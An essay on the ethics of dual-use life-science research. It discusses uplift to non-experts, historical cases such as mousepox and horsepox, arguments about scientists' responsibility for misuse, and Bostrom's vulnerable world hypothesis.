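# Researchers' responsibility when a project could let non-experts cause a catastrophe

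## What is being asked of researchers when they choose a project?

Some research done for good reasons produces knowledge that other people could use to do great harm. Most of the known cases come from the life sciences, where research on how a disease spreads or why a vaccine fails may help both doctors and someone who wants to start an epidemic. Scientists, governments and philosophers have argued for decades about what research groups owe the public when they take on such work. The question is hardest when a result could give people with no scientific training the means of mass killing.

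This question tends to come up in ordinary funding decisions. A committee at a medical research institute might, for example, review a proposal to develop a better treatment for a serious infection by simplifying a laboratory technique that only a few specialists can now perform. Someone with the simpler version could also cause an outbreak. The applicants mean no harm, the treatment would save lives if it worked, and no one on the committee can say who will be reading the results in ten years. The committee cannot easily ask the team to keep the treatment and drop the simplification, because the easier technique is a large part of what would make the treatment affordable and let other laboratories check it.

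Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives the general form of such cases. Someone is considering a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge has both good and bad uses, and the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead. The last condition is needed because almost any knowledge has some bad use, and a committee that rejected every project for that reason would fund almost nothing.

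### Terms

Dual-use research is done for a legitimate purpose but has results that other people could use to do harm. As Gillum (2025) recounts in *Balancing Innovation and Safety*, the phrase first referred to work with both military and civilian applications, and export law still uses it in roughly that way.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is dual-use research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health or security on a large scale. Official and scholarly definitions share this core but differ in emphasis. The US government's older wording, which Salloch (2018) adopts in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, requires that the misuse be direct and the threat significant and broad. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), stresses how easily people could misapply the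 work, "with no, or only minor, modification". Rappert and Selgelid (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, stress scale and keep the term for research whose misuse could be catastrophic. Ease matters a great deal for a person without training, and a finding that a weapons programme would need years to exploit might fail that test while still counting as DURC on the test of scale.

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its DURC policies with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal money for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. In general, gain-of-function research means experiments that scientists expect to give an organism new or stronger properties. The dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. The policy's category is broader and includes, for example, the creation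 of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of research results to cause mass death or comparable damage to society. A non-expert, or novice, is someone with no professional training or laboratory experience in the relevant field. Uplift is how much a result, tool or AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what was already available. Marginal risk is the risk a project adds beyond what would exist if the group did not do it.

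Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse, and an example with invented figures may help. Suppose a novice using everything already in print has one chance in 100,000 of completing some harmful task, and a new method raises this to ten in 100,000. The uplift is nine in 100,000. That is small for any one person, but if a thousand people tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from about one in a hundred to almost one in ten. The project's marginal risk depends on how many people try, how much damage each success would do, and what happens elsewhere. If another laboratory were going to publish the same method a year later, the project would account for roughly one year of the extra danger.

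### Four routes to harm

WHO uses a single word, biorisk, for the chance of harm from accidents, inadvertent misuse and deliberate misuse. That category is too coarse for a group choosing a project, because the same study can be quite safe in one respect and very dangerous in another. It helps to separate four ways the harm could come about.

A laboratory accident is the most familiar way research can cause harm. A worker catches an infection, or a pathogen accidentally escapes. Because the cause lies in the laboratory, the research group can reduce the risk through training, equipment and containment. Specialists call preventing such accidents biosafety. They use biosecurity for protection against theft and deliberate misuse, and as Salloch notes, the debate about dual use research of concern (DURC) is mainly about biosecurity.

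A state programme has its own staff, money and secure sites. The UK Parliament's briefing *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009) points out that the Soviet Union and Iraq both ran secret biological weapons programmes while they were parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. A published shortcut might save such a programme time, but it would less often determine whether the programme could go ahead at all.

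A trained scientist or technician could also decide to do harm. This person already has much of the tacit knowledge the work demands, the practical skill and judgment that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or from a mentor. But fairly few people have this training, and many of them work in places where someone can watch for trouble. British law, for example, provides for vetting staff in laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins.

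Most of these protections don't apply to non-experts. They have no employer to vet them and no registered laboratory to inspect, and there are enormous numbers of them. Very few want to commit mass murder, and the difficulty of the work has held back those who do. No agency created or maintains this barrier, so if a project makes a harmful technique simple, nobody can restore the protection it removes. This can happen even if the project has a perfect safety record, because containing a pathogen doesn't stop a method from spreading. The group therefore also has to consider what its success would make easy for strangers, even if every member behaves impeccably.

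Experts have long disagreed about the factual question of how much difficulty would remain after a given project. According to the UK Parliament briefing, many British scientists in 2009 thought that Americans had overstated the terrorist threat from new methods of making DNA, because anyone using those methods would still face many technical hurdles to making a working weapon. Officials and scientists nonetheless worried that the threat would grow as the technology became cheaper and better.

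### Choosing, publishing and giving access

A group can try to prevent misuse when deciding whether to do the work, then how much to publish, and later who may have the materials, the software or the finished technology. Gillum calls the first decision "upstream". It differs in kind from the later decisions about who gets a result, because it determines whether there will be a result at all.

The simplest reason to treat the choice of project separately is that a group can postpone a project but cannot unlearn what it finds. Withholding the paper is only a partial remedy. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, lists other ways findings spread: conference talks, posters, patents, informal conversation, online drafts and theft by hackers. American constitutional law also strongly limits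 the government's power to restrict the communication of results it did not pay for.

People and money also become committed. By the time a result exists, a funder expects something to show for its money, and a doctoral student may have spent three years on work they need to publish. Two staff members of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, told the National Academies that natural enthusiasm can lead researchers to exaggerate the benefit of their work, and that researchers can discount the risk when they lack specific information about it, such as what adversaries might do. A person in that position is a poor judge of whether to suppress the finding, and refusing to publish at that stage harms people who acted in good faith throughout.

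The National Academies concluded that intervening early is more appropriate than intervening at publication, and likely to be more effective. The record of journals is consistent with this but does not prove it. According to the UK Parliament briefing, the Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2009. Editors flagged 28 for security review and rejected or amended none of them. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six more papers in 2015 and 2016, with the same outcome. Very few submissions may have been dangerous, or editors may nearly always find grounds to publish a paper that is finished, competent and useful. The figures fit either explanation.

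A group that chooses its project early does so when it knows least about what it will find. The United States Government asks researchers to judge, before they apply for federal money, whether relevant experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a harmful outcome. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This test may well miss a result that surprises its own discoverers, so the policy also requires researchers to keep reassessing the work, to halt it at once if it may have crossed the policy's threshold, and to report this within 24 hours.

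The choice is also rarely between yes and no. Salloch objects to the common phrase "dual-use dilemma" partly because nobody has to pick between permitting everything and banning everything. The imaginary committee could ask whether a different experiment would serve the same medical aim with less danger, an option that Gillum traces to the ethicist Nicholas Evans and that no longer exists once the experiment is over.

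### Three cases

According to *Trust in Science*, a group of scientists published a letter in 1974 calling for a temporary ban on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar, California, refined the ban and partly lifted it the following February. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference and held it while the technique was still new. The participants agreed to make containment part of the design of experiments and to match it to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Containment addresses accidents, but it doesn't stop someone from using a published paper to cause harm.

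People weighed the security risks of the 2001 mousepox study only after the result existed, when it was too late to choose whether to produce it. Australian researchers who hoped to control pests by making mice infertile were surprised to find that their altered virus killed even vaccinated mice, and publication set off a debate about whether someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way. Gillum writes that people began to think about the security risks only once the paper was out, but *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* says the Australian government had considered the matter and judged publishing safer, in part because another group might otherwise stumble on the same effect in a contagious virus without any warning.

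The purpose of recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists had considered extinct for decades, was clear from the start. In March 2017, the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine from a horsepox virus that a University of Alberta team had recreated with the company's money. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) introduced a published debate on whether anyone should have recreated the virus.

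Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publishing the work had made smallpox technically easier to produce and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. Neither objection depends on an unexpected laboratory result. A funder could have put Koblentz's questions to the company before funding the work, whereas critics of the mousepox team would have needed to foresee something that the team did not. The dispute over the 2011 bird flu experiments likewise centred on manuscripts that the researchers had already written.

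### Who faces the choice

A frontier research group here means any group working close enough to the limits of what is possible that its decision can determine, at least for a while, whether a new capability exists. University laboratories are the traditional example, but biotechnology firms also qualify, and the horsepox project needed one of each. The United States Government now defines a research institution to include companies, partnerships and sole proprietors, although its policy binds only those that receive or apply for federal funds and encourages the rest to follow it.

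Someone in a research group has to notice a project's dangers before anyone can weigh them, but many researchers do not know that they face a choice. The National Academies found that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity, and one Stanford biologist told them that a researcher could have a distinguished career without ever engaging with the subject. Nearly a decade later, WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still described limited awareness as a central obstacle.

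AI developers are the latest researchers to face questions about dual use. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) extends the concept to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people can misuse them indirectly. Such a model might help a novice with many different tasks, including ones its makers never considered, so its uplift is harder to foresee than that of a single experiment. American policy is more lenient toward this work than toward work with living agents. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless the project involves certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals, and its funding rules cover even AI-designed viruses only when a proposal includes plans to make them. Until then, it is largely the developer who decides whether to go ahead.

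## Are researchers responsible for what strangers do with their results?

A stranger who uses a research group's results to kill people will have planned the attack, gathered the means and carried it out, probably without the researchers knowing beforehand. Many scientists conclude that the stranger is entirely responsible. They make a serious case, arguing that knowledge is neutral, that the stranger chose freely and that free inquiry is valuable.

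### The case against responsibility

One view is that scientists find things out and other people decide what to do with the results. On this view, a fact about how a virus enters a cell has no purpose of its own and is equally true for a doctor and a murderer. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, calls the supposed barrier between discovery and use the "scientific firewall". The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin relied on this barrier after a magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section. In a remark that Thomas Douglas quotes, he assigned the use and misuse of knowledge to "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists".

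The misuser's free choice also seems to relieve the researcher of responsibility. The researcher did not intend the harm, did not know about it and could not have stopped it. If people were responsible for what others freely chose to do with their work, everyone would have to answer for the worst thing any stranger might do with it, including chemistry teachers, locksmiths and mapmakers. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, accepts the principle behind this argument, that people are responsible only for what they can control.

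Another argument concerns scientific freedom. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, argued in 1947 that understanding nature is so demanding that scientists can accept no handicap, and that artificial limits on their subject matter are "unthinkable". Marie Curie reminded an audience that nobody knew radium would be useful in hospitals when she and her colleagues discovered it. If scientists had to justify every project by its foreseeable uses, they might miss such discoveries. Some researchers still draw the line where Guillemin did. In *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* (2022), a workshop participant described university biotechnologists who felt that thinking about uncertain effects was "not their job at all".

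Thomas Douglas calls the resulting position scientific isolationism: scientists may choose their projects without morally appraising how people are likely to use the results.

### Neutral facts and useful tools

Koepsell compares the firewall to the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. He grants that the slogan makes some sense, since nobody can blame a crossbow. But the dispute is about the person who made the knowledge available, and the fact that a crossbow can't be blamed doesn't settle whether someone should have sold it to a particular customer. Thomas Douglas makes the point with the example of a company that sells a household cleaning chemical which some buyers could turn into illegal drugs. Most people would expect the company to consider that before deciding what to sell and to whom. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so anyone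 who wants to treat it differently has to justify doing so.

Knowledge, unlike cleaning fluid, may be worth having for its own sake, but that would excuse scientists from thinking about misuse only if the value of knowledge outranked everything else. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, points out that nobody believes it does, because nobody would hand over their children for chemical testing, however much scientists would learn. Thomas Douglas adds that a society that ranked knowledge above everything else would pay for hospitals and schools only as far as they helped science.

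The claim that results are neutral is also weaker for some results than for others. Discovering a law of physics leaves almost all the practical work undone. A team that simplifies a technique until untrained people can perform it has made something for use and increased the number of people who can use it.

### When another person does the harm

Suppose a man loads his hunting rifle, leaves it on a bench beside a public footpath and drives into town. A passer-by picks it up and kills someone. Only the passer-by is a murderer, but few people would say that the owner did nothing wrong.

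The harm was foreseeable. Anyone who thought about it would have seen that a walker might pick up the rifle and someone could die, even though the owner could not have known who would take it or when. If a burglar had cut open a locked steel cabinet to get the rifle, most people would not blame the owner, because he had taken reasonable care.

Heather Douglas adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person does so unknowingly but should have known. The rifle's owner was negligent if he never thought about the footpath, and reckless if he noticed the walkers and left anyway. Both charges depend on the risk being unreasonable. If he had dropped the rifle to save a child from drowning, he might have foreseen the danger and still acted rightly. Douglas's own example is speeding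 through a city to get an injured person to hospital, compared with speeding for fun. A project that would save many lives is somewhat like the drive to hospital, so foreseeable misuse alone does not make it wrong.

The intervening-agent argument fails because one person's blame does not reduce another's. The murderer is no less guilty because the owner was careless, and the owner is still to blame for the carelessness. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Heather Douglas applies this to experiments that make viruses more transmissible or deadly. Anyone who released such a virus would be the most to blame, but the scientists who developed the knowledge might be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. Because someone else freely chose to release the virus, the scientists could be guilty of negligence or recklessness, but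 not murder. The chemistry teacher is not to blame, since teaching ordinary chemistry does not create an unreasonable risk.

Ehni reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. He imagines a scientist who publishes basic research and details how it could make a bacterium more harmful. Some months later, an attacker uses the article. The scientist did not knowingly contribute to the attack or encourage it, but did supply something it depended on. Ehni compares this to leaving a pile of stones in the street, which is usually harmless but may be negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw through windows and the person leaving them should have known. He concludes that the scientist bears a low degree of responsibility, but that even this can justify strict duties when the outcome is fatal.

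The comparison with a rifle left on a bench is imperfect. It is too hard on researchers because a rifle is ready to fire, whereas a scientific paper may be useless to someone without the skill to apply it. The public also gains nothing from the rifle but may benefit from the research. In another respect the comparison is too lenient, because the owner can come back and lock the rifle away, while researchers cannot take back a method once they have published it.

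### Freedom of research

A person can have a right to do something and still be wrong to do it. Thomas Douglas therefore distinguishes isolationism from the view that governments should leave scientists free to choose their own aims. That view may be a good reason to oppose censorship, but it doesn't help a scientist who is already free to pursue a project decide whether to pursue it. Koepsell opposes policing thought, but he also observes that people often morally judge conduct they would never want a government to regulate.

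Defending Bridgman therefore requires showing that being a scientist cancels duties that everyone else has. Some jobs do this, such as Heather Douglas's example of a defence lawyer, who need not report a client's past crimes. This is acceptable because the legal system assigns other people to uncover those crimes, but nobody has a matching task in science. Institutions can share some of the work, as review boards do for experiments on human subjects. To take it over completely, they would have to follow every decision in a project and be able to overrule the researchers, who would then lose the freedom they wanted to protect.

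She also argues that outsiders could not do the job well. Before the test of the first plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end human life. Hans Bethe, who was working on the project, worked out that this could not happen. Probably no one outside the project would have thought of the danger and been able to rule it out. But this was a physics question about an accident. Assessing the risk of deliberate misuse also involves predicting who would use the bomb, and Bethe's training prepared him less well for that. Some physicists nonetheless accepted the wider responsibility. According to *The past and future of RRI*, a history of the movement for responsible research and innovation, James Franck thought that scientists could "no longer disclaim direct responsibility" for how people used their discoveries.

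Heather Douglas still gives considerable weight to freedom. She thinks the vast majority of research programmes should continue, although scientists may need to change how they carry them out.

### Blame afterwards and care beforehand

If the rifle's owner comes home and finds it still on the bench, there is no death to blame him for, but he was just as careless. Ehni calls responsibility for what has already happened retrospective. Prospective responsibility covers the duties someone has in advance, such as parents' duty to look after their children. The two usually go together, since people tend to blame someone for a harm that he or she had a duty to guard against. But luck also affects whether harm occurs, so a research group can be careless without doing any damage, or careful and still have a murderer use its work.

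A group needs to know its duties before it chooses a project. The prospect of blame is a poor substitute when the possible harm is mass death, because no researcher could compensate the victims. Fear of blame might also tempt a group to avoid learning about the danger. This would not excuse the group, since Feinberg counts wilful blindness to the size of a risk as a form of negligence.

Researchers are usually expected to foresee what a reasonable person in their position would have thought of. Heather Douglas suggests that this may be easier to judge for scientists than for most people, because they work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their research. Researchers also make many predictions in their grant applications. If the imaginary team that wants to simplify a laboratory technique tells its funder that ordinary hospitals will be able to use the new version,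 it has predicted that people with less skill can succeed. It cannot then say that nobody could have foreseen that strangers with less skill might succeed too.

Thomas Douglas argues that such forecasts have some value, even though scientists do not know what they will find and know even less about who will use it. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and evidence that some group wants such a weapon than when there is neither. A government deciding whether to let companies sell arms to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, but few people would let it ignore how the rebels might use them. Assessing every experiment in detail would take up too much of a scientist's time, but applying a rule of thumb would take very little.

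### Five criteria for preventable harm

In 2008, Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed five criteria for when life scientists are obliged to prevent a harm. The work became the first study in Kuhlau's thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research* (2013). All five criteria are applied here to the imaginary project, whose team is still waiting for the committee's decision.

| The harm must be | The simplified technique |
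|---|---|
| within scientists' professional responsibility | Yes. The team would create the easier technique itself. |
| within their professional capacity and ability to prevent | Partly. The team can redesign or drop the project, but it cannot watch strangers. |
| reasonably foreseeable | Yes, if the team knows that the difficulty of the technique is what holds people back. |
| proportionally greater than the benefits | Unknown. The treatment could save many lives, and nobody has estimated the danger. |
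| not easier to bring about by other means | Unknown. If an attacker already has a simpler route, the project may add little. |

Until someone has looked into the two unknowns, the team cannot say whether it has a duty to prevent the harm, so it must at least find out. The duty to consider misuse has to come first, because otherwise nobody would know when the other duties applied.

Kuhlau and colleagues tested six proposed duties. They rejected general duties to prevent bioterrorism and to take part in responding to it, because life scientists can't reasonably take on either. They found it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the possible negative implications of their research, protect access to sensitive material, technology and knowledge, and report activities of concern. None of these duties is unconditional. The thesis later defended a responsibility to sometimes withhold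 findings.

Their conclusion awkwardly limits scientists' obligations to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable, when catastrophic misuse of any particular result is usually improbable. The rifle's owner could not defend himself by pointing out that nearly all walkers are honest. Heather Douglas weighs both the size of a harm and its probability, so a very large harm can call for care even when it is unlikely. Kuhlau's thesis moves partway in this direction by applying the precautionary principle to dual-use research. Under that principle, a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has established that it will occur.

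### Declining a line of inquiry

The six duties did not include turning a project down. In 2005, however, the InterAcademy Panel, an international network of science academies, declared that scientists should refuse to do research that has only harmful consequences for humankind. It added that a clear conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement. The rule against purely harmful research excludes very few projects, since almost any study has some conceivable benefit.

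Koepsell goes further, arguing that scientists should extend the Belmont principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice to humanity as a whole. American ethics boards apply these principles to experiments on people, but they protect only the volunteers in a study, not the people whom its results might later kill. Koepsell also argues that scientists should be ready to refuse an inquiry whose "only or most likely application is harmful or deadly".

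Koepsell's main example is ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches, so a single release could destroy nearly all life. It poses no natural danger for research to guard against, and there is no remedy to discover. Koepsell concludes that a scientist who thought of it would have a duty not to take the idea beyond theory.

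He also offers a rough formula in which research into something very dangerous is justifiable only if L + P > R, where R is the risk, L is the likelihood that someone else will discover and use the thing, and P is the potential benefit of investigating it now. For ice-nine he sets R at 100, L at 99 and P at 0, so the research fails by one point. If R were 90, the same research would pass despite having no potential benefit. The formula also adds a likelihood to a benefit when the two have no common unit, and his argument is more convincing without it.

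Neither Koepsell nor the academies settle the imaginary committee's problem. The simpler technique would most likely be used to treat patients, but the worry is about an unlikely use that would do far more damage. Heather Douglas thinks forbidding a line of research is very hard to justify, because scientists cannot be sure what they will discover, knowledge has value, and there are often other ways to limit the harm. But she is discussing prohibition, and a researcher might have good reason to turn down a project that no government should ban.

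### Good intentions

Researchers accused of endangering the public often answer that they meant to help. This is usually true, and it matters because a careless scientist should not be treated as a murderer, but good intentions are no measure of how dangerous the work is. In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (May 2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argued that ethical debate pays too much attention to researchers' intentions. People recombine, adapt and reuse knowledge in settings its creators never considered. For example, developers built digital contact tracing to support public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it raised fears of long-term surveillance.

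Williams-Jones would ask instead who is in a position to notice a risk, and what that person is able and willing to do about it. Researchers shape what a project produces, funders decide what to reward, and governments often regulate only once a technology is in circulation, so no one controls the whole process. He insists that sharing responsibility in this way does not reduce it, but in practice it easily can if each party assumes that another is keeping watch. When researchers choose a project, they are often the ones in a position to notice a risk, because before the work begins they may be the only people who know enough about it.

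He also warns against using "dual use" as an accusation. If colleagues treat anyone whose project has a dangerous application as reckless, researchers will learn to keep quiet about such applications, which would harm a system that depends on scientists to raise concerns early.

### Rare expertise

Heather Douglas thinks scientists must avoid negligence and recklessness for the same reason that drivers must, not because scientists have a special kind of duty. But she thinks the burden is much heavier for scientists, because they can do more good and more harm and nearly always work on unfamiliar ground.

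The same reasoning supports a stronger duty for a group with rare skills, because it can see dangers that others would miss and its decision is more likely to determine whether the result exists. In its guidance, the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) similarly asks researchers to assess their own work because the person who generates the knowledge should be the best qualified to judge it. The Swedish nuclear scientist Pär Olsson had to rely on officials' judgment when he wanted to send about five grams of natural uranium abroad for tests, and getting permission took almost six months, according to Universitetsläraren's *Great responsibility falls on researchers*. Olsson was certain that the samples had no military use, but found that some officials could follow his reasons while others might not believe him.

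Experts in a technique are not necessarily experts in crime or terrorism, however, and enthusiasm can still lead them to misjudge their own projects. Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, would therefore give part of the task to others who are more likely to judge without bias. Researchers with rare expertise have a stronger duty to look for danger and explain it to others, but their expertise does not entitle them to clear their own project.

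### Students and junior employees

A doctoral student rarely chooses the project. The supervisor won the grant, and the student may need that supervisor's reference to find a job. If people are responsible only for what they can control, the student is less responsible. DTU's rules fit this view, since they make the head of department responsible for the process even when someone else carries out the assessment.

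But junior researchers often do the experiments. Heather Douglas notes that scientists make some important choices while adjusting a method or interpreting data, and that these choices may never appear in the published report. A student may therefore be the first to notice that a technique has become far easier than anyone planned. *Startup Ethics*, a study of scientists and engineers at the blood-testing company Theranos, interprets "do no harm" as including attempts to prevent certain harms and to warn the people at risk, and someone can give a warning without having authority over the project.

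At the least, a junior researcher should raise a serious concern with someone who can act on it, and should not help to hide the danger. If the supervisor dismisses a grave concern, the student may have to go over the supervisor's head or ask for different work. Leaving is a lot to ask of someone who could lose a degree or a visa, especially if a replacement would arrive the next month. Thomas Douglas suggests that a person may still have a reason not to join a group that wrongfully makes misuse possible, even if their own contribution makes no difference. That reason will not always outweigh what the student would lose by leaving. A supervisor who could redesign the project with little sacrifice has much less of an excuse.

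Junior staff also need somewhere to take their concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' *The "What if?" of Dual-Use Research Awareness* warns that teaching scientists about dual use will leave more of them worried about a project or a colleague. It adds that the organisations promoting this training had not fully worked out what worried scientists should do next. Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013) reports Kuhlau's view that individuals need organisational support to meet their responsibilities. A senior researcher could start by naming someone outside the project whom students can approach, and promising that nobody will lose their position for doing so.

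### What the duty requires

A research group should first try to foresee who could use the result it hopes for and what those people would no longer need to learn. For most projects this takes a few minutes and turns up nothing serious. If it does turn up something serious, the group has to find out what is already available and whether a different design would serve the same purpose. It should then consult people outside the team, including someone who understands deliberate misuse. Sometimes the group cannot make the danger small enough for the benefit to justify it, and should decline the project.

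Professional codes already contain much of this. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, which describes a Swiss initiative, compared eight codes and guidelines and identified a common set of rules. Scientists should routinely assess their projects for possible misuse, modify them to reduce the risk, and report and document the risks they find. The rules don't include turning a project down, although a group that could never do so would have little reason to assess the risks.

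Ehni describes duties like these as imperfect duties in Kant's sense, which leave room for judgment about when and how to act. For example, nobody has to help everyone, but a person who never helps anyone has failed in the duty to help others. Researchers likewise do not have to prevent terrorism, foresee every use of their work, abandon a field because someone might misuse it, or guarantee that no harm will follow. If a group inquires carefully, takes good advice and goes ahead for sound reasons, and a stranger still uses its work to kill, the group has contributed to a disaster without neglecting its duty.

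## Could a non-expert do serious damage?

The care a research group owes the public depends partly on how many people could misuse its result. Only a few thousand people can use a dangerous technique that takes ten years to learn, but if a beginner can learn it in a month, almost anyone can use it, and the group can no longer count on the good character of the people who have it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. A field of 1,000 specialists would have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person, while a population of ten million would have a chance of over 99.99%. Each of those ten million is almost certainly harmless, and nobody could pick out the dangerous ones in advance. Even so, the research group can foresee that someone among them would be willing, much as the owner of the rifle could foresee trouble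 if ten million people used the footpath.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning to its extreme with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough.

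In the story, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. If the government closes the physics departments, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. Scientists in other countries will make the discovery on their own. Governments might become willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after a few cities have been destroyed.

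Hundreds of people could together ruin civilisation by each destroying one city. Bostrom thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, as long as a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would do so even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000.

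The story illustrates the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals before they act and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

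A research group cannot assume its result is safe just because using it would take some skill and patience. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If such a team could build one small nuclear device, most cities might well survive. But if it could make a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, only one team would need to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

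Having fewer people who want to do harm would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take thousands of attackers or just one to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the willing population then makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, which is about 5% of the range. Bostrom is more hopeful about the early years of a technology, when perhaps only experts in one type of laboratory can use it and employers can screen them, but a project that simplifies the technique shortens that period.

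Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes, and he warns about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. His warning is a much stronger objection to Bostrom's remedies, which include extremely close surveillance of everybody, than to a research group's own decision to leave a project alone.

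The figure of one in a million is also a guess. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, helped develop the American guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the work raised the questions of what people were ordering and with what intent, and that he and his colleagues did "much less" about intent. A different figure could change the argument a great deal. If only one person in a billion were willing, a population of ten million would have about a 1% chance of containing one.

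The thought experiment also leaves out the need for skill. Anyone who wants to set off one of Bostrom's imaginary bombs can do so, whereas most people who tried to misuse a real laboratory technique would fail.

### When many people are each likely to fail

A large number of people can outweigh a high rate of failure. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
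| People able to make an attempt | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Share who are willing | one in a million | one in a million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of successful attacks | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The last row is the product of the first three. Each novice is a hundred times less likely to succeed than an expert, but there are ten thousand times as many novices, so the expected number of attacks is a hundred times higher. A committee told only that 99.9% of novices would fail might be wrongly reassured.

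The multiplication works only if willingness and skill are unrelated. If they are linked, the correct formula is

expected attacks = N × (average willingness × average chance of success + covariance),

where N is the number of people. The covariance is positive if the people who are more willing also tend to be more skilled, and negative if they tend to be less skilled.

Whether the willing people are also the talented ones can matter more than anything else in the formula. Suppose one novice in a hundred has a 10% chance of success and the others have no chance, which gives an average of 0.1%. About ten of the ten million are willing. If willingness has nothing to do with talent, the expected number of attacks is still 0.01. With the same averages, it rises to 1 if all ten willing people happen to be talented and falls to zero if none of them are.

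Willingness to cause a catastrophe could be linked to lower or higher capability. Years of training usually give a person a career, colleagues and a good deal to lose, and someone with delusions may struggle to sustain months of careful work. If willing novices were a hundred times less capable than the average novice, the novices in the table would be no more dangerous as a group than the experts. But a determined person can practise, and an organisation can recruit skilled people. Bostrom points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. He also expects that a first successful attack would give many people the idea, so willingness may grow as attacks become easier.

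### What written instructions leave out

Many scholars think that a real novice's chance of success is far lower than 0.1%, because reading about a technique is very different from being able to do it. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and those people often did not know which part of what they did made the laser work.

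In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argued that experience and good organisation had mattered more than materials and documents, both in state biological weapons programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo. Knowledge was spread across teams whose members had learned to work together, and secrecy made it harder for them to share it. If large programmes with trained staff struggled for these reasons, a lone beginner with a scientific paper would seem to have very little chance of making a biological weapon.

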